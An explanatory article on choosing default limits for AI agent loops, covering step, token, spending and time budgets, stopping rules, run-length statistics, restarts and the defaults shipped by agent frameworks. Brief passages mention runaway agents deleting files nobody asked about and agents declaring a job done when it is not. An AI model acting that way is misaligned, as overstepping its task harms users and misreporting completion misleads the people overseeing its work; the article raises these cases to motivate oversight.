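# Setting default limits on AI agents' steps, tool calls and spending in interactive chat, batch work and high-risk tool use

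## How an agent loop runs and what a budget limits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, which may search the web, run a command on a computer, send an email or make a payment. The model outputs a tool call, the software around it runs the call and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. The number of rounds is not fixed in advance. A question about the files in a folder may take two or three, while a change to a large program can take more than a hundred.

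Because the loop has no fixed length, developers set limits on it, such as a maximum number of rounds, a spending cap or a time-out. A default is the limit that applies when nobody has chosen another one. A good default is hard to choose because the same product may serve a person asking a question in a chat window, a company running ten thousand documents through an agent overnight, and an engineer giving an agent access to a live database. A limit that suits one of them can be useless or frustrating for another.

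### One run in four turns

Anthropic illustrates the loop with an example in the documentation for its agent-building toolkit. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file that handles logins. The model first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then reads the login file and the test file. Next it edits the login file and reruns the tests, which now pass. Finally, it reports the fix in a response that contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

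A run is the whole attempt, from the request until the agent finishes, fails or hits a stop. A turn, which many sources call a step or an iteration, is one pass through the loop, consisting of one model response and any resulting tool calls. The repair took four turns and five tool calls, because two of the turns contained two calls each. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. With a cap of three, the code would have been fixed and the tests would have passed, but the run would have returned an error message instead of the answer, because the closing sentence also takes a turn.

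The word "turn" has two meanings in this field. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on use of the coding agent Claude Code, a turn is everything the agent does until it finishes, asks a question or a person interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a turn may contain dozens of passes through the loop. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also separates turns by human input. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers, equates one run with one "application-level turn", but the max_turns setting in OpenAI's toolkit counts passes inside a run. From here on, "turn" means a single pass, and "stretch of work" means the time an agent works between two human inputs.

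### What a budget can count

A budget is a limit on the turns, tool calls, tokens, money or time that an agent may use. When several agents work together, an operator can also cap how many run at once. People set these limits to prevent waste or damage, but each limit measures them only indirectly and misses different cases.

Turns are easy to count and explain, and a turn limit stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing command. But it doesn't limit how much work the agent does within one turn. TanStack's *maxIterations*, a reference page for web developers, notes that a single pass can still emit many parallel tool calls.

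A limit on tool calls applies even within a single response, so if an agent requests 300 searches at once, a cap of 50 calls blocks most of them. But the cap counts every call equally, whether it reads a file or deletes a database. It also doesn't restrict an agent that writes pages of reasoning without calling any tools.

Tokens are the pieces of words in which models read and write text, and providers bill by them. A token limit can stop an agent that copies enormous log files into its own history, even though the agent may have taken only an ordinary number of turns. It doesn't prevent short messages with large effects, such as an instruction to transfer money, which takes only a few dozen tokens. Two budgets of 100,000 tokens can also permit runs of very different lengths, depending on which tokens count. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, a reference page for another toolkit, defines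 a total that includes everything the model reads and writes, so the same early text counts again at every turn. In an experiment in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the budget counts only the text the agent generates, not the replies from its tools.

The cost of a run depends only loosely on how many tokens it uses. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, explain that most providers charge the most for text the model writes, less for new text it reads, and least for text it has read recently. Cutting tokens can even raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a case in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results increased the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. A spending cap catches a run that uses an unexpectedly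 expensive model, even if the token count looks normal. But a cap on model fees misses a harmful deletion command, because the fees for it are almost nothing, and it does not cover what the agent buys with a payment tool.

Only a time limit will stop an agent that is stuck on a command that never finishes. A command waiting for a password that nobody will type, for example, uses no tokens and never completes its turn, so the agent never reaches a token or turn limit. But a time limit doesn't restrict how much work is done before it expires. Anthropic notes that subagents, which the first agent starts to do parts of a job, let more work happen at the same time, and ten minutes may therefore include the work of one agent or of fifty.

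The last limit is on the number of agents running at once. It restrains fan-out, in which work multiplies because one request starts many tool calls, subagents or further requests, and some of these start more of their own. It doesn't stop a single agent from looping forever, or a thousand agents from running one after another.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of turns

A language model keeps no memory of its own between one response and the next. At each turn the software sends it the whole history again: the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, and every earlier response and result. Suppose the fixed part is s tokens long and each turn adds g tokens. The first turn reads s tokens, the second reads s + g, and turn number n reads s + (n − 1)g. Over n turns the model reads

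ns + gn(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With s = 5,000 and g = 2,000, a run of 10 turns reads 140,000 tokens and a run of 50 turns reads 2.7 million, so five times as many turns means about nineteen times as much reading. The fiftieth turn alone accounts for 103,000 tokens. From the seventh turn onwards the accumulated history outweighs the fixed prompt in the total.

Providers reduce this cost through caching. They store the processed form of text the model has just read and charge less, often around a tenth of the normal price, when the same text is sent again. The right-hand column below applies that discount to the example, assuming the cache works perfectly and storing text in it costs nothing extra.

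| Turns | Input tokens read | Equivalent number of full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | 34,700 |
| 25 | 725,000 | 120,200 |
| 50 | 2,700,000 | 362,700 |
| 100 | 10,400,000 | 1,222,700 |

Even with the caching discount, going from 10 turns to 50 multiplies the input cost by ten. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens the model processes, so a token cap and a spending cap that match on short runs will diverge on long ones.

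In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) recomputed the cost of 600 published coding runs and found that it rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so five times the turns costs about seven times as much. Cost rose less steeply than in the example, partly because real histories grew more slowly. Tool results averaged 294 tokens on turns that read files or ran commands and 787 on turns that edited files, so 2,000 tokens per turn is a high assumption for agents of this type. The rest of the difference came from caching, which supplied 98.6% of the input tokens. That figure deserves some caution because Kumar and Pandey simulated a near-perfect cache and did not observe a real one. A bigger problem for setting limits is that the collection leaves out every run that reached its maximum number of turns, so it lacks the long runs that limits are meant to control.

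Two techniques can slow the growth in token use. Many agents summarise their older history when it approaches the maximum length the model can take in, at the risk of losing instructions from early in the conversation. An agent can also hand parts of the job to subagents, each of which starts with a short history and so has less to re-read. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) explains that this can save tokens because a single agent's token use grows with the square of its steps. But it also found that agents that split up their tasks used far more tokens on two test sets where the single agent had learned only short, simple strategies.

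### What happens at the limit

A hard limit is one that software outside the model enforces by ending the run or refusing the call. Nothing the model writes can change it, but many toolkits check limits only between responses, so the last response may exceed them. The drawback is that a hard limit can stop a task partway through. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes runs that hit the turn limit in the middle of a chain of tool calls. The agent had apparently done part of the job, but the user could retrieve neither a final answer nor the last tool result.

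With a soft limit, the agent or a person gets a warning and work continues. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) combines a soft limit with a hard one. Its agent answers questions about long videos, receives warnings once it has used 65% of its budget, and must give an answer when the budget runs out. On 217 questions that the researchers collected because earlier runs had ended without an answer, the warnings cut average token use by about 12%. (The word has a second use here too: Strands Agents calls its token caps "soft" because one long response can exceed them.)

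At a check-in, the agent pauses, keeps its state and asks a person whether to continue. OpenAI advises developers to treat a request for human approval this way, as a paused run that later resumes from the same point. Little is lost if somebody answers within a minute, but if nobody is there, the check-in works like a hard limit until somebody notices the pause.

Limits on steps, tool calls and spending take effect when a total reaches a set amount. A circuit breaker responds to a pattern, such as the same error five times in a row or a sudden rise in calls, so it can act long before a budget runs out.

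### False stops and runaway runs

A limit can cause a false stop or fail to prevent a runaway run. A false stop ends a run that would have succeeded if it had continued, as the cap of two turns would have done in the login repair. A runaway run keeps using resources or acting without useful progress, or goes beyond what the person asked for. Even a short run can be a runaway, such as one in which the agent starts deleting files nobody mentioned by its third turn.

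*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that can run endlessly in an open-source project called bisheng. The code keeps calling the model until a reply contains no tool call. Each time the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back. The code has a break statement, but it exits only an inner loop, and the outer loop continues with no limit on iterations or time. Hou and colleagues conclude that a limit has to cover the path that actually repeats. Many frameworks offer suitable limits, but developers omit them, set them to ineffective values or attach them in the wrong place.

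It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent on its sixtieth turn is one edit away from passing the tests or going in circles. The length of a run gives some indication. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agents repeatedly on the same coding problems, the expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files, and models generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on problems that every model solved. But some expensive runs succeed, and any limit low enough to stop every agent that is going in circles will also stop some of those. Where to set the limit depends on how long successful runs usually take and on how much harm it does to stop a run too early or too late, which varies a good deal with the setting.

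### Three settings

What matters most in setting a job's limits is who is present, how many runs start together, and what a single call can damage.

In interactive chat, a person is present, starts one or a few runs, and sees the results soon afterwards. They can interrupt a runaway run and answer the agent's check-ins. If a limit stops a run that should have continued, it is often only a minor nuisance, because the person can tell the agent to carry on.

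Batch work is unattended, and many runs start together over a list of items, so a fault in the instructions affects all of them before anyone looks. A limit on each run doesn't limit the total for the job. In the example above, a cap of 50 turns holds each run to 2.7 million input tokens, but a batch of 1,000 items can still read 2.7 billion. False stops can also accumulate overnight, leaving hundreds of items unfinished.

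Tool use is high-risk when a single call can cause serious or irreversible harm, for example by moving money, deleting data or changing a live system. Such calls seem rare. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Budgets of turns or tokens protect poorly against high-risk calls, because the harmful call may come first and use few tokens. The limit has to apply to the call itself, by refusing it, capping the amount or requiring a person's approval.

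These settings overlap. An engineer may chat with an agent that can change a production database, and a batch job may use high-risk tools. For example, an agent might close thousands of dormant customer accounts overnight, with nobody watching, and the closures would be hard to undo. A cap on turns per account would not stop the agent from closing the wrong accounts, because each closure takes only a few turns.

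## How run lengths, costs and possible harm determine a limit

When an agent has worked for 20 turns without finishing, the tokens it has used shouldn't affect whether it continues, because stopping won't recover them. The decision should depend on how likely another turn is to finish the job, what a finished job is worth, and what the turn will cost.

### When another turn is worth taking

Let h be the chance that a run still in progress finishes in its next turn, V the value of a finished run, c the cost of the turn and d the expected harm from it. Another turn is worth taking if

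hV > c + d

The cost c covers model fees, tool fees and the time of anyone waiting. Expected harm is the chance of a harmful action multiplied by the loss it would cause, so a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000 counts as $1 a turn. V has to be an average over all finished runs, including those that end in a wrong answer, because an agent can declare a job done when it isn't.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, weigh coding runs in much the same way, as the value of a solved task minus the cost of reaching it, but without a term for harm. They report costs and success rates separately rather than choosing one value for a solved task. An operator can't avoid that choice, since every limit implies some value for V.

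The rule gives one fixed cut-off if h falls as the run gets longer and c + d doesn't. Once hV drops below c + d, it stays below, so no series of further turns is worth taking. Every turn before that point was worth taking. The operator can calculate the cut-off from past runs and apply it to all new ones.

If h is constant, no such point exists. If every turn has a 2% chance of finishing a $20 job, a turn is worth $0.40 however long the run has lasted. The agent should therefore continue until the job is finished if each turn costs $0.25, and should not start if each turn costs $0.50. In practice, the growing history makes later turns more expensive, which usually creates a cut-off anyway.

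Looking one turn ahead goes wrong when h starts low and rises. The agent that repaired the login file had no chance of finishing before its fourth turn, so the rule would have stopped it immediately. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a paper on when agents should stop acquiring tools, gives the condition for a known sequence of steps: stopping is best only if the payoff now is at least as high as the payoff at every later point. For uncertain runs, the equivalent is to compare the chance of finishing by each possible later limit with the number of turns the agent can expect to use. This matters most for a product with mixed jobs. If questions finish by turn 5 and code changes finish between turns 30 and 60, a run at turn 10 seems to have almost no chance of finishing on the next turn but may well be worth continuing to turn 60. Separate limits for the two kinds of job would avoid the problem.

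Some agents also have a usable result before they finish, so the benefit of continuing is only the further improvement they can expect. *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines this expected gain as the average amount by which the attempt's final score will exceed its current score, counting any fall as zero. Suppose an attempt has a score of 0.55 and is equally likely to end at 0.75 or 0.35. The expected gain is 0.10, provided the agent can still submit the earlier result. The GainCtrl controller stops an attempt when a small predictor estimates that the gain is at or below a threshold.

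A coding agent that can't restore an earlier version may break a patch that already worked. Yang and colleagues calculate how an early stop affects the success rate by multiplying three quantities: the share of runs that the rule stops, the share of those runs whose patch would have changed afterwards, and the share of those changes that repair the patch minus the share that break it. If later changes break more patches than they repair, stopping early raises the success rate and saves money.

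### An invented example with 1,000 runs

In this invented example, an operator lets an agent attempt 1,000 jobs. The agent has finished 700 by turn 10, 850 by turn 20, 900 by turn 40 and 920 by turn 80. The other 80 never finish. For simplicity, we assume that jobs finish midway through each interval.

Raising the limit from 10 turns to 20 affects the 300 runs still going at turn 10. Half of them finish after five more turns on average, which takes 750 turns, and the other half use all ten without finishing, which takes 1,500. The operator pays for 2,250 turns and gets 150 more completions, or 15 turns for each. The same calculation gives the other rows, and the last column shows the most a turn can cost if a completion is worth $20.

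| Limit | Runs affected | Extra completions | Extra turns | Turns per extra completion | Break-even cost of a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1,000 | 700 | 6,500 | 9.3 | $2.15 |
| 10 to 20 | 300 | 150 | 2,250 | 15 | $1.33 |
| 20 to 40 | 150 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | $0.40 |
| 40 to 80 | 100 | 20 | 3,600 | 180 | $0.11 |

If a turn costs $0.05, the last 20 completions, which come between turns 40 and 80, cost $9 each, and a limit of 80 is worthwhile. If somebody is waiting and their time adds $0.20 a turn, each of those completions costs $45, which is more than it is worth. Completions between turns 20 and 40 cost $12.50 each, so the best of these limits is 40. If nobody is waiting but each turn carries $1 of expected harm, the cost per turn is $1.05. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 turns is still worthwhile, at $15.75 per additional completion, but raising it from 20 to 40 would cost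 $52.50 per additional completion, so the limit should be 20.

However, a low turn limit is a poor way to reduce harm. Cutting the limit from 80 to 20 reduces the total from 14,850 turns to 8,750, which removes only 41% of the expected harm and loses 70 completions. If separate checks on dangerous calls cut the expected harm by 99%, to $0.01 a turn, the cost per turn falls to $0.06 and the limit of 80 is worthwhile again. Excluding the cost of the checks, the operator is then about $9,700 better off over the 1,000 runs than with the limit of 20 alone.

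The loss from a wrong limit also depends on the setting. With turns at $0.05, a limit of 20 instead of 80 loses about $1,100 in net value. Letting the 80 hopeless runs continue to turn 1,000 would cost $3,680 more than stopping them at 80, and the extra turns would make up 83% of all turns in the batch. With $1 of expected harm per turn, a limit of 80 instead of 20 costs about $5,000. *BAGEN* (2026) calls a false stop a "false abort" and failing to stop a hopeless run a "false continue".

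All of this assumes that a stop is final. With a check-in at turn 20, the operator doesn't lose the 70 later completions, because a person can let those runs continue. If each of the 150 interruptions costs $0.50 of somebody's attention, the total is $75, compared with $1,400 of lost completions under a hard limit. So a product with a person present can set a check-in much earlier than a hard limit.

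### Estimating run lengths from logs

To do this calculation in practice, an operator needs to know how many runs finish by each turn. The log of past runs can supply this, but an existing limit distorts it. If the software has always stopped runs at turn 25, the operator can't tell from the log how many of the stopped runs would have finished at turn 26 or turn 60, and so can't conclude that 25 turns is enough.

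Statisticians call such runs censored. The operator knows they lasted at least 25 turns without finishing, but not what would have happened next. Excluding them makes the agent look faster and more reliable than it is, while counting them as failures makes it look worse than it is.

The standard remedy is a survival curve, which shows the share of runs still unfinished after each turn. The Kaplan–Meier method builds the curve by taking each turn separately. If r runs are in progress at the start of a turn and f of them finish during it, the share that gets through the turn unfinished is 1 − f/r. Multiplying these shares together gives the curve:

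S(n) = (1 − f₁/r₁) × (1 − f₂/r₂) × … × (1 − fₙ/rₙ)

A run that hits a limit at turn 20 counts in r up to turn 20 and then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose half of the 1,000 invented runs had a limit of 20 turns and half had a limit of 80. At turn 20, 150 runs are unfinished, and the lower limit stops 75 of them. Of the other 75, 25 finish by turn 40 and another 10 by turn 80, so the log contains 885 completions. Counting the 75 stopped runs as failures gives an unfinished share of 11.5% at turn 80, and leaving them out gives 4.3%. The survival curve gives the correct share, 0.3 × 0.5 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 8%.

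*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the method to the step at which agents claim a reward, and treats agents that haven't claimed one by step 20 as censored. It also reports the area under the curve up to that step. The area up to a given limit equals the average number of turns a run uses under that limit, which is 8.75 for a limit of 20 in the invented example. Someone setting a limit can therefore use the same curve to find both how many runs finish and the average number of turns they use.

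The curve can't extend past the highest limit in the log. If every run had a limit of 20, the operator would know that 15% were unfinished but could only guess how many would finish under a higher limit. To find out, the operator could give a small random sample of runs a much higher limit, if the tools those runs use make that safe.

The accuracy of a Kaplan–Meier estimate also depends on why runs stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats runs that reach a step limit as censored because the test software sets the limit in advance, regardless of what the agent does. It excludes runs that ended because the software couldn't parse the model's output, since a parsing failure is itself evidence about how the run was going. Interruptions by people raise the same problem. If someone stops an agent because it is going in circles, that run had poor prospects,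 and treating it as censored makes the estimate too optimistic. A token cap may similarly bias a curve measured in turns, because it cuts off runs with unusually long outputs.

Crashes need different treatment because a crashed run will never finish. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs finish in the first ten turns, 20 then crash, and 15 of the remaining 30 finish in the next ten turns. Treating the crashes as censored gives an estimated completion rate of 75%, although only 65 runs finished. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator when several endings compete. It multiplies the share of all runs still running at the start of each period by the share of those that finish during it, then adds up the results. Here that gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 65%.

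A simpler approach is to set the limit at a percentile, such as the turn by which 99% of successful runs have finished. This keeps the rate of false stops constant but doesn't account for the cost of each turn. In the invented example, the 99th percentile of successful runs is between turns 40 and 80, whatever the price of a turn. At $1.05 a turn, the best limit is 20 turns, by which only 92% of successful runs have finished.

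Estimating a high percentile also takes more data than people may expect. The chance that n independent runs all fall within the 99th percentile is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 runs. It takes about 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one beyond the 99th percentile, and 2,995 for the 99.9th. Ten attempts at each of 30 jobs don't count as 300 independent runs, because attempts at the same job tend to have similar lengths. A single run beyond the percentile is also little evidence of how long the longest runs get.

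An operator who has recorded runs to the end can test a lower limit by replaying them. Yang and colleagues show that a rule which only stops a run, or picks one of its earlier results, leaves everything before the stop unchanged. Cutting the recorded runs off at turn 30 therefore gives the same distribution of results and costs as a real limit of 30, provided the recordings faithfully capture what the agent saw and produced and the limit doesn't change how the agent behaves. An agent that knows it has 30 turns may plan differently, and testing that requires new runs. Comparing two rules on the same recordings is also more precise than comparing them on fresh runs. They estimate that detecting a two-percentage-point change in the success rate takes 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with fresh runs.

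### Starting again instead of continuing

An operator who stops a run can give up on the job or start it again from the beginning. Computer scientists have studied the choice between continuing and restarting for decades, in programs whose running time depends partly on chance.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a randomised search program 10,000 times on the same puzzle, a partly completed grid with missing entries to fill in. Half of the runs solved it after backtracking at most once, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% hadn't finished after a million. Since all the runs in each test worked on the same problem, the differences came from the program's random choices. Gomes and colleagues call such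 distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that very long runs are rare but common enough that the average doesn't settle as more runs are added. Restarting the program after a short time cut off these long runs and made the search up to a hundred times faster on some hard problems.

A restart helps when a fresh attempt is likely to finish sooner than the attempt in progress. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives a quick test: if the median running time is less than half the mean, restarts reduce the expected time. The reason is that an attempt cut off at the median succeeds half the time, so the job takes two attempts on average and at most twice the median in total. More generally, if a share p of attempts finish by time t, restarting at t gives an expected time of

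t(1 − p)/p + the average time of the attempts that finish by t

For the 1,000 invented runs, restarting after 10 turns takes 9.3 turns per completion (10 × 0.3/0.7 + 5), while continuing from turn 10 to turn 20 takes 15. Restarting looks clearly better. If every attempt had the same 70% chance of finishing, restarting would eventually finish all the jobs, including the 80 that never finish on the first attempt.

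That conclusion assumes that the 300 unfinished runs were unlucky, but those jobs may have been harder. If they never finish within ten turns, each restart wastes ten turns. The log looks the same in both cases because it holds one run per job. The explanation doesn't affect the choice of a single limit, which applies to the whole mixture of jobs, but it determines whether restarting is worthwhile. The operator can find out by restarting a sample of the unfinished jobs. In this example, a fresh ten-turn attempt is a better use of turns than continuing to turn 20 if it finishes more than half of the sampled jobs.

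Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in 1993 that when the distribution of running times is known, restarting after the same well-chosen time on every attempt is optimal. For an unknown distribution, they proposed a universal schedule of mostly short attempts with occasional longer ones. In units of ten turns, the first attempts would last 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 20 and 40 turns. The expected time is worse than the optimum by at most a logarithmic factor. But *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that this factor can make the schedule slower than never restarting, for example when the program always takes the same time. Lorenz also warns that a badly chosen restart time can be much worse than never restarting.

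Agents fit the theory only partly. Sampling makes their attempts differ, so a fresh run may avoid an early mistake. Search programs sometimes need added randomness to vary in this way, as Gomes, Selman and Kautz's did in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*. An agent that runs with almost no randomness would probably repeat the same mistake. A more serious difference is that the search programs could recognise a correct solution, whereas an agent may finish with a wrong answer. Without a reliable check, such as a set of tests, the operator can't tell whether the job needs another attempt.

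The rising cost of each turn strengthens the case for restarting. In the earlier token example, one run of 50 turns reads 2.7 million tokens, while five runs of ten turns read 700,000 in total. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares a long agent run with repeated single queries to the same model. Because the chance that all independent attempts fail is the product of their individual chances of failure, it measures how much each dollar reduces the logarithm of the chance of failure. At equal cost, the agent's chance of success approached certainty more slowly than that of the repeated queries. Restarting can work only for tasks that a short attempt can solve.

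The cost of a new attempt also matters when deciding whether to restart. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats attempts as a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box costs money to open and contains an unknown prize. When all boxes are alike, the best strategy is to keep opening them until the expected improvement over the best prize so far is less than the cost of opening another. When attempts either succeed or fail, this becomes the rule for turns, applied to whole attempts.

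Restarting is unsafe once an agent has changed something outside its own run. A search program can discard an attempt without consequences, and in Zhao and colleagues' GainCtrl experiments every attempt begins from the initial state of a simulated environment. But restarting an agent doesn't undo an invoice payment or an email to a customer, and a second attempt may repeat them. Automatic restarts therefore suit agents that only read data or work on a disposable copy. Otherwise the software has to undo the first attempt or make repeated actions harmless, for example with a unique reference that stops a bank from processing the same payment twice.

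### Whether agents have a half-life

Lorenz also notes that restarts neither help nor harm if a program has the same chance of finishing at every moment. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has proposed a constant rate of failure, not of finishing, for AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he uses data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks and records how long each task takes a person. He found that the agents' success rates roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human.

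An agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If T is the half-life, the success rate on a task that takes a person t minutes is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, had a half-life (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of 59 minutes, so it should succeed on about a quarter of two-hour tasks. The predicted task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the half-life, or 19 minutes, while METR measured 15. For 99% success, the predicted length is about one seventieth of the half-life. Ord attributes this pattern to long tasks having many steps, any of which can end the attempt, and to agents rarely recovering from mistakes.

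Ord's model is more useful for deciding how large a job to give an unattended agent than for deciding when to stop it. It measures a task by how many minutes a person would need, and an agent might complete a one-hour task in 12 turns or in 150. An agent that is going in circles adds turns while the human task length stays the same. The data also compare success on different tasks and don't track how the chance of finishing changes during a run, which the stopping rule depends on. The model therefore doesn't show that a long run is no more likely to fail at turn 60 than at turn 6, or that no particular turn is a good place to stop.

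In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, Ord drops the constant failure rate and accepts a reanalysis that fits a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it gets through the early part of a task.

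Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, high for some tasks and low for others. As tasks get longer, agents soon stop succeeding at the high-rate ones, so the remaining successes come mostly from the low-rate ones. The average failure rate then appears to fall, although it is constant within each task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his first paper. The invented log is ambiguous in the same way, because hard jobs and bad luck leave the same record.

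Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. If the rate falls during a task, requiring two successes should be equivalent to more than doubling the task's length, and if it rises, to less than doubling it. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of more than a doubling. For all five leading models in the older of two data releases, runs from separate batches pointed to less than a doubling, which suggests a rising failure rate.

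The evidence for a rising rate is weaker than the evidence for rejecting the earlier inference. In the newer release, three of the five leading models for which the same comparison was possible gave a similar result. When Zhao kept only tasks with human times measured in trials, none of the ten leading models showed this result clearly. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. This can't be tested with METR's data because each task appears at only one length. The same pattern could arise if tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. Zhao suggests separating the two explanations by running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

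## The limits that agent products and frameworks ship with

A new product usually has no past runs for the operator to calculate a limit from, so the first limit tends to be the toolkit's default, which is often no limit at all.

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK lets an agent run until the model finishes, unless the developer caps its turns or spending. Anthropic considers this fine for well-defined jobs but warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time, and it calls a budget "a good default for production agents". Strands Agents doesn't cap turns or tokens either unless the developer asks for it. Docker Agent, which runs agents described in a configuration file, can cap spending, tokens and working time but caps none of them by default, according to Docker's *Budget*.

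LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to the companies that run the models. Its limits are optional too. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* allows 25 calls and $5 per session, which readers could easily mistake for defaults.

The agent in Microsoft's code editor VS Code can make up to 25 requests, according to VS Code's *AI settings reference*. It then asks the user whether to continue, judging by a 2025 programming question that coderapp republished. LangGraph, a framework for building an agent as a graph of connected steps, has a default limit of 25 graph steps, according to *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a reference entry from its maker, LangChain. Secondary guides often give a default of ten turns for OpenAI's Agents SDK, but OpenAI's own guide to running agents gives no number.

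GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has two other kinds of limit. By default, its autonomous mode, autopilot, can prompt the agent to keep working up to five times, according to the blog vibecodehq. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) introduced an option for users to cap a session's use of AI credits, GitHub's billing unit.

| Product | Documentation from | What the limit counts | Default | At the limit |
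|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | February 2026 | Turns | Often reported as 10 | Exception, or a final output the developer supplies |
| Claude Agent SDK | Late 2026 | Turns; dollars | None | Error result with a session that can resume |
| LangGraph | July 2026 | Graph steps | 25 | Error |
| Strands Agents | August 2026 | Turns; output tokens; total tokens | None | Run ends with a stated reason and a reusable history |
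| Docker Agent | August 2026 | Dollars; tokens; working time | None | Run ends, with no offer to continue |
| LiteLLM | Late 2026 | Model calls; dollars | None | Gateway refuses further calls |
| VS Code agent mode | August 2026 | Requests | 25 | Asks whether to continue |
| Copilot CLI, autopilot | May 2026 | Continuation messages | 5 | No further continuation messages |
| Copilot CLI, credit limit | July 2026 | AI credits | None | Asks to raise the limit, or ends an unattended run |

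These defaults are the makers' choices and only weak evidence that the numbers suit anybody's work. Makers seldom publish their reasons. LangChain gives a short one for a related setting, which accepts no limit below 25 because a lower value "would break otherwise-valid runs". If a developer sets that limit to ten steps, the software rejects the value and uses the next one in its configuration, or the default, so the agent may get a higher limit than the developer wanted.

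Some makers test their defaults. Kasper (2026) describes in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* how the VS Code team runs each new model on the team's own set of tasks and retunes the defaults before release. In one set of 40 test runs, the highest reasoning setting used more tokens than the next-highest and solved slightly fewer tasks. Kasper also mentions a limit on tool calls but doesn't report testing where to set it.

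### Why equal numbers allow different amounts of work

The login repair described earlier took four turns and five tool calls. In a LangGraph graph with one node that calls the model and another that runs the tools, the same repair would take seven steps, because the agent calls the model four times and runs tools after three of those calls. With this graph, the limit of 25 steps allows 13 turns. With a third node that trims the history before each model call, the repair would take 11 steps and the limit would allow only eight turns, although the agent does the same work. LangChain warns that complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally and suggests raising it for them.

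It is less clear what VS Code's limit counts. The setting counts "requests", while Kasper describes a tool-call limit, which may be the same check. The distinction probably matters little in ordinary coding. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed sampled records of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, covering 761 million model calls, and found that the ratio of model calls to tool executions was nearly one to one. But the two limits would differ sharply for an agent that calls for dozens of searches in one turn.

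Token use also depends on the size of each call. The Copilot records contain 95 trillion tokens, or about 125,000 per model call, so 25 average calls process about 3.1 million tokens. In the earlier example, which had smaller prompts and a shorter history, the model read 725,000 tokens over 25 turns.

Pydantic AI, a Python toolkit, has separate limits for model requests and tool calls. Pydantic's *Agents* explains that the tool-call limit counts only successful calls, so it does not stop an agent that keeps calling a broken tool. To stop that agent, the developer needs a limit on requests or on retries of that tool.

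Each of autopilot's five continuations can include many turns. GitHub's *The agent loop* explains that when the loop ends in autopilot, the software checks whether the model has marked the task as complete. If not, it sends a message telling the model to keep working, and the loop starts again. Five continuations allow six loops, so a job that takes 30 turns per loop could reach 180 turns.

### When the count starts again

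The effect of a limit also depends on when the software resets its count of what the agent has used. Strands Agents resets its count each time a program calls the agent. If a chat product calls the agent once per message, a cap of 25 turns allows up to 250 turns over ten messages. In the Claude Agent SDK, a message that is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new turn count. The spending total carries over between messages but resets when the conversation is cleared.

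Docker Agent applies one budget to the whole session, covering every message the user sends and all subagents. Docker explains that if each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its budget by starting more agents. For instance, 20 subagents with $0.50 each could spend $10. Developers who want separate budgets can create named ones, and several agents can share one.

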